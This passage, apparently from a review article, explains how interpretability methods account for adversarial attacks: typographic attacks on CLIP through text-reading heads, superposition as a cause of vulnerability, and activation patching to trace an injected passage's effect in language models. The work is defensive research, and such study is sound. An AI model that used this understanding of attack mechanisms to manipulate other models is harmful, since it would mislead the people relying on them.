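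Liu and colleagues then turned the attention of these heads away from the image patches. On a new set of photographs with misleading words, mean accuracy for the five models rose from 57.7% to 76.7%. Accuracy on clean photographs had been 81.5%, so the intervention closed about four-fifths of the gap, although the comparison is rough because the clean and attacked sets come from different sources. With the heads chosen by Hufe and colleagues' method, accuracy on the same images reached only 71.4%. Text-reading heads that the earlier method missed therefore probably caused some of the behaviour it left unexplained.

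The intervention lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 0.4 points. Choosing the heads by the first score alone reduced it by 1.0 point, but this drop shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers suppressed a head only if its output was unusually strong for that image.

For the cat labelled "goose", these results support a fairly complete explanation. The altered region is the writing, the feature is the word, and a small group of heads carries information about the word to the summary token. The results do not establish how the model weighs the word against the cat once information about both has reached that token. The explanation also depends on the model having parts specialised for processing text, and an invisible perturbation may not act through any specialised part.

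### Overlapping features inside a network

One proposed mechanism for invisible attacks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. When the network reads feature $j$, it gets

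$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, v_j^{\top} v_i ,$$

where $h$ is the internal activity, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $v_i$ is its direction, of length 1. The sum is interference from the other features.

On ordinary images few features are active, so the interference is small. An attack can raise many features slightly so that their interference adds up. For example, suppose the direction for "goose" has an overlap of 0.05 with the direction for each of 100 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.1 raises the reading for "goose" by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, though nothing in the image resembles a goose. On this account, the network responds to a feature that isn't there, whereas Ilyas and colleagues hold that it responds to a real pattern that people can't see.

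Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. They couldn't control superposition directly in ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so they used a sparse dictionary to count active features. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked in many small steps activated 351.

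The rise fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of cause. The count could also rise because the dictionary describes attacked images poorly. A simpler one-step attack activated only 128 features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of real models' vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap in larger networks. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and used the overlap between classes in that layer to predict the side effects of an attack. In one case, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared the predicted and actual effects on all classes except the original and the target.

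On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with a layer of only two dimensions. With ten dimensions, it was 0.16, so the prediction accounted for less than 3% of the variation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The theory therefore works best for unusually compressed networks, and the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. Part of its high correlation also comes from having only two dimensions, because two numbers then determine the changes in all ten scores, and a movement towards the target class leaves the other scores little freedom to vary.

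Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their experiments on small networks also show that networks can share an error because their features overlap in the same way, which makes it harder to treat transfer as a sign that a pattern exists in the data. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

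Both studies explain why networks are vulnerable in general. Unlike the CLIP studies, neither changes a network's internal activity during a single attacked prediction to see whether the original answer returns.

### Patching activations in language models

For language models, the usual way to test such an account is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the second prompt again, but replaces the activity at one layer and word position with the activity from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the inserted activity was enough to carry that information.

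The best-known demonstrations of this method use ordinary prompts, but it could also trace the effect of an injected passage. The experimenter would run the model once with the passage and once with harmless text of the same length in its place, so that the word positions match. Copying activity from the attacked run into the clean one tests whether that activity is sufficient for the wrong answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

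If $s$ is the score of the wrong answer, the share of the attack's effect that the copied activity reproduces in the clean run is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{clean}}} .$$

If the clean score is −2, the attacked score is 6 and the patched score is 4, patching reproduces 6 of the 8 points that the attack added, a share of 0.75. Copying all of the activity from the attacked run would give a share of 1 but explain nothing, because it just repeats that run. A result is useful only if a small part of the model gives a high share. The shares of different parts may not add up to 1, because two parts can carry the same information.

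*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies patching to language models that read conflicting pieces of code. It cautions that the result depends on the pair of prompts, the size of the patched component and the measure of behaviour. Patching gives evidence that a component contributes causally to the behaviour in one setup, but it doesn't fully explain the model's algorithm.

There may also be no single component that decides the prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an image classifier one at a time. Each suppression lowered the score of the correct class slightly, by 0.098 on average, but none changed a prediction. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. If an attack also spreads its effect across features, the experimenter has to patch groups of them together.
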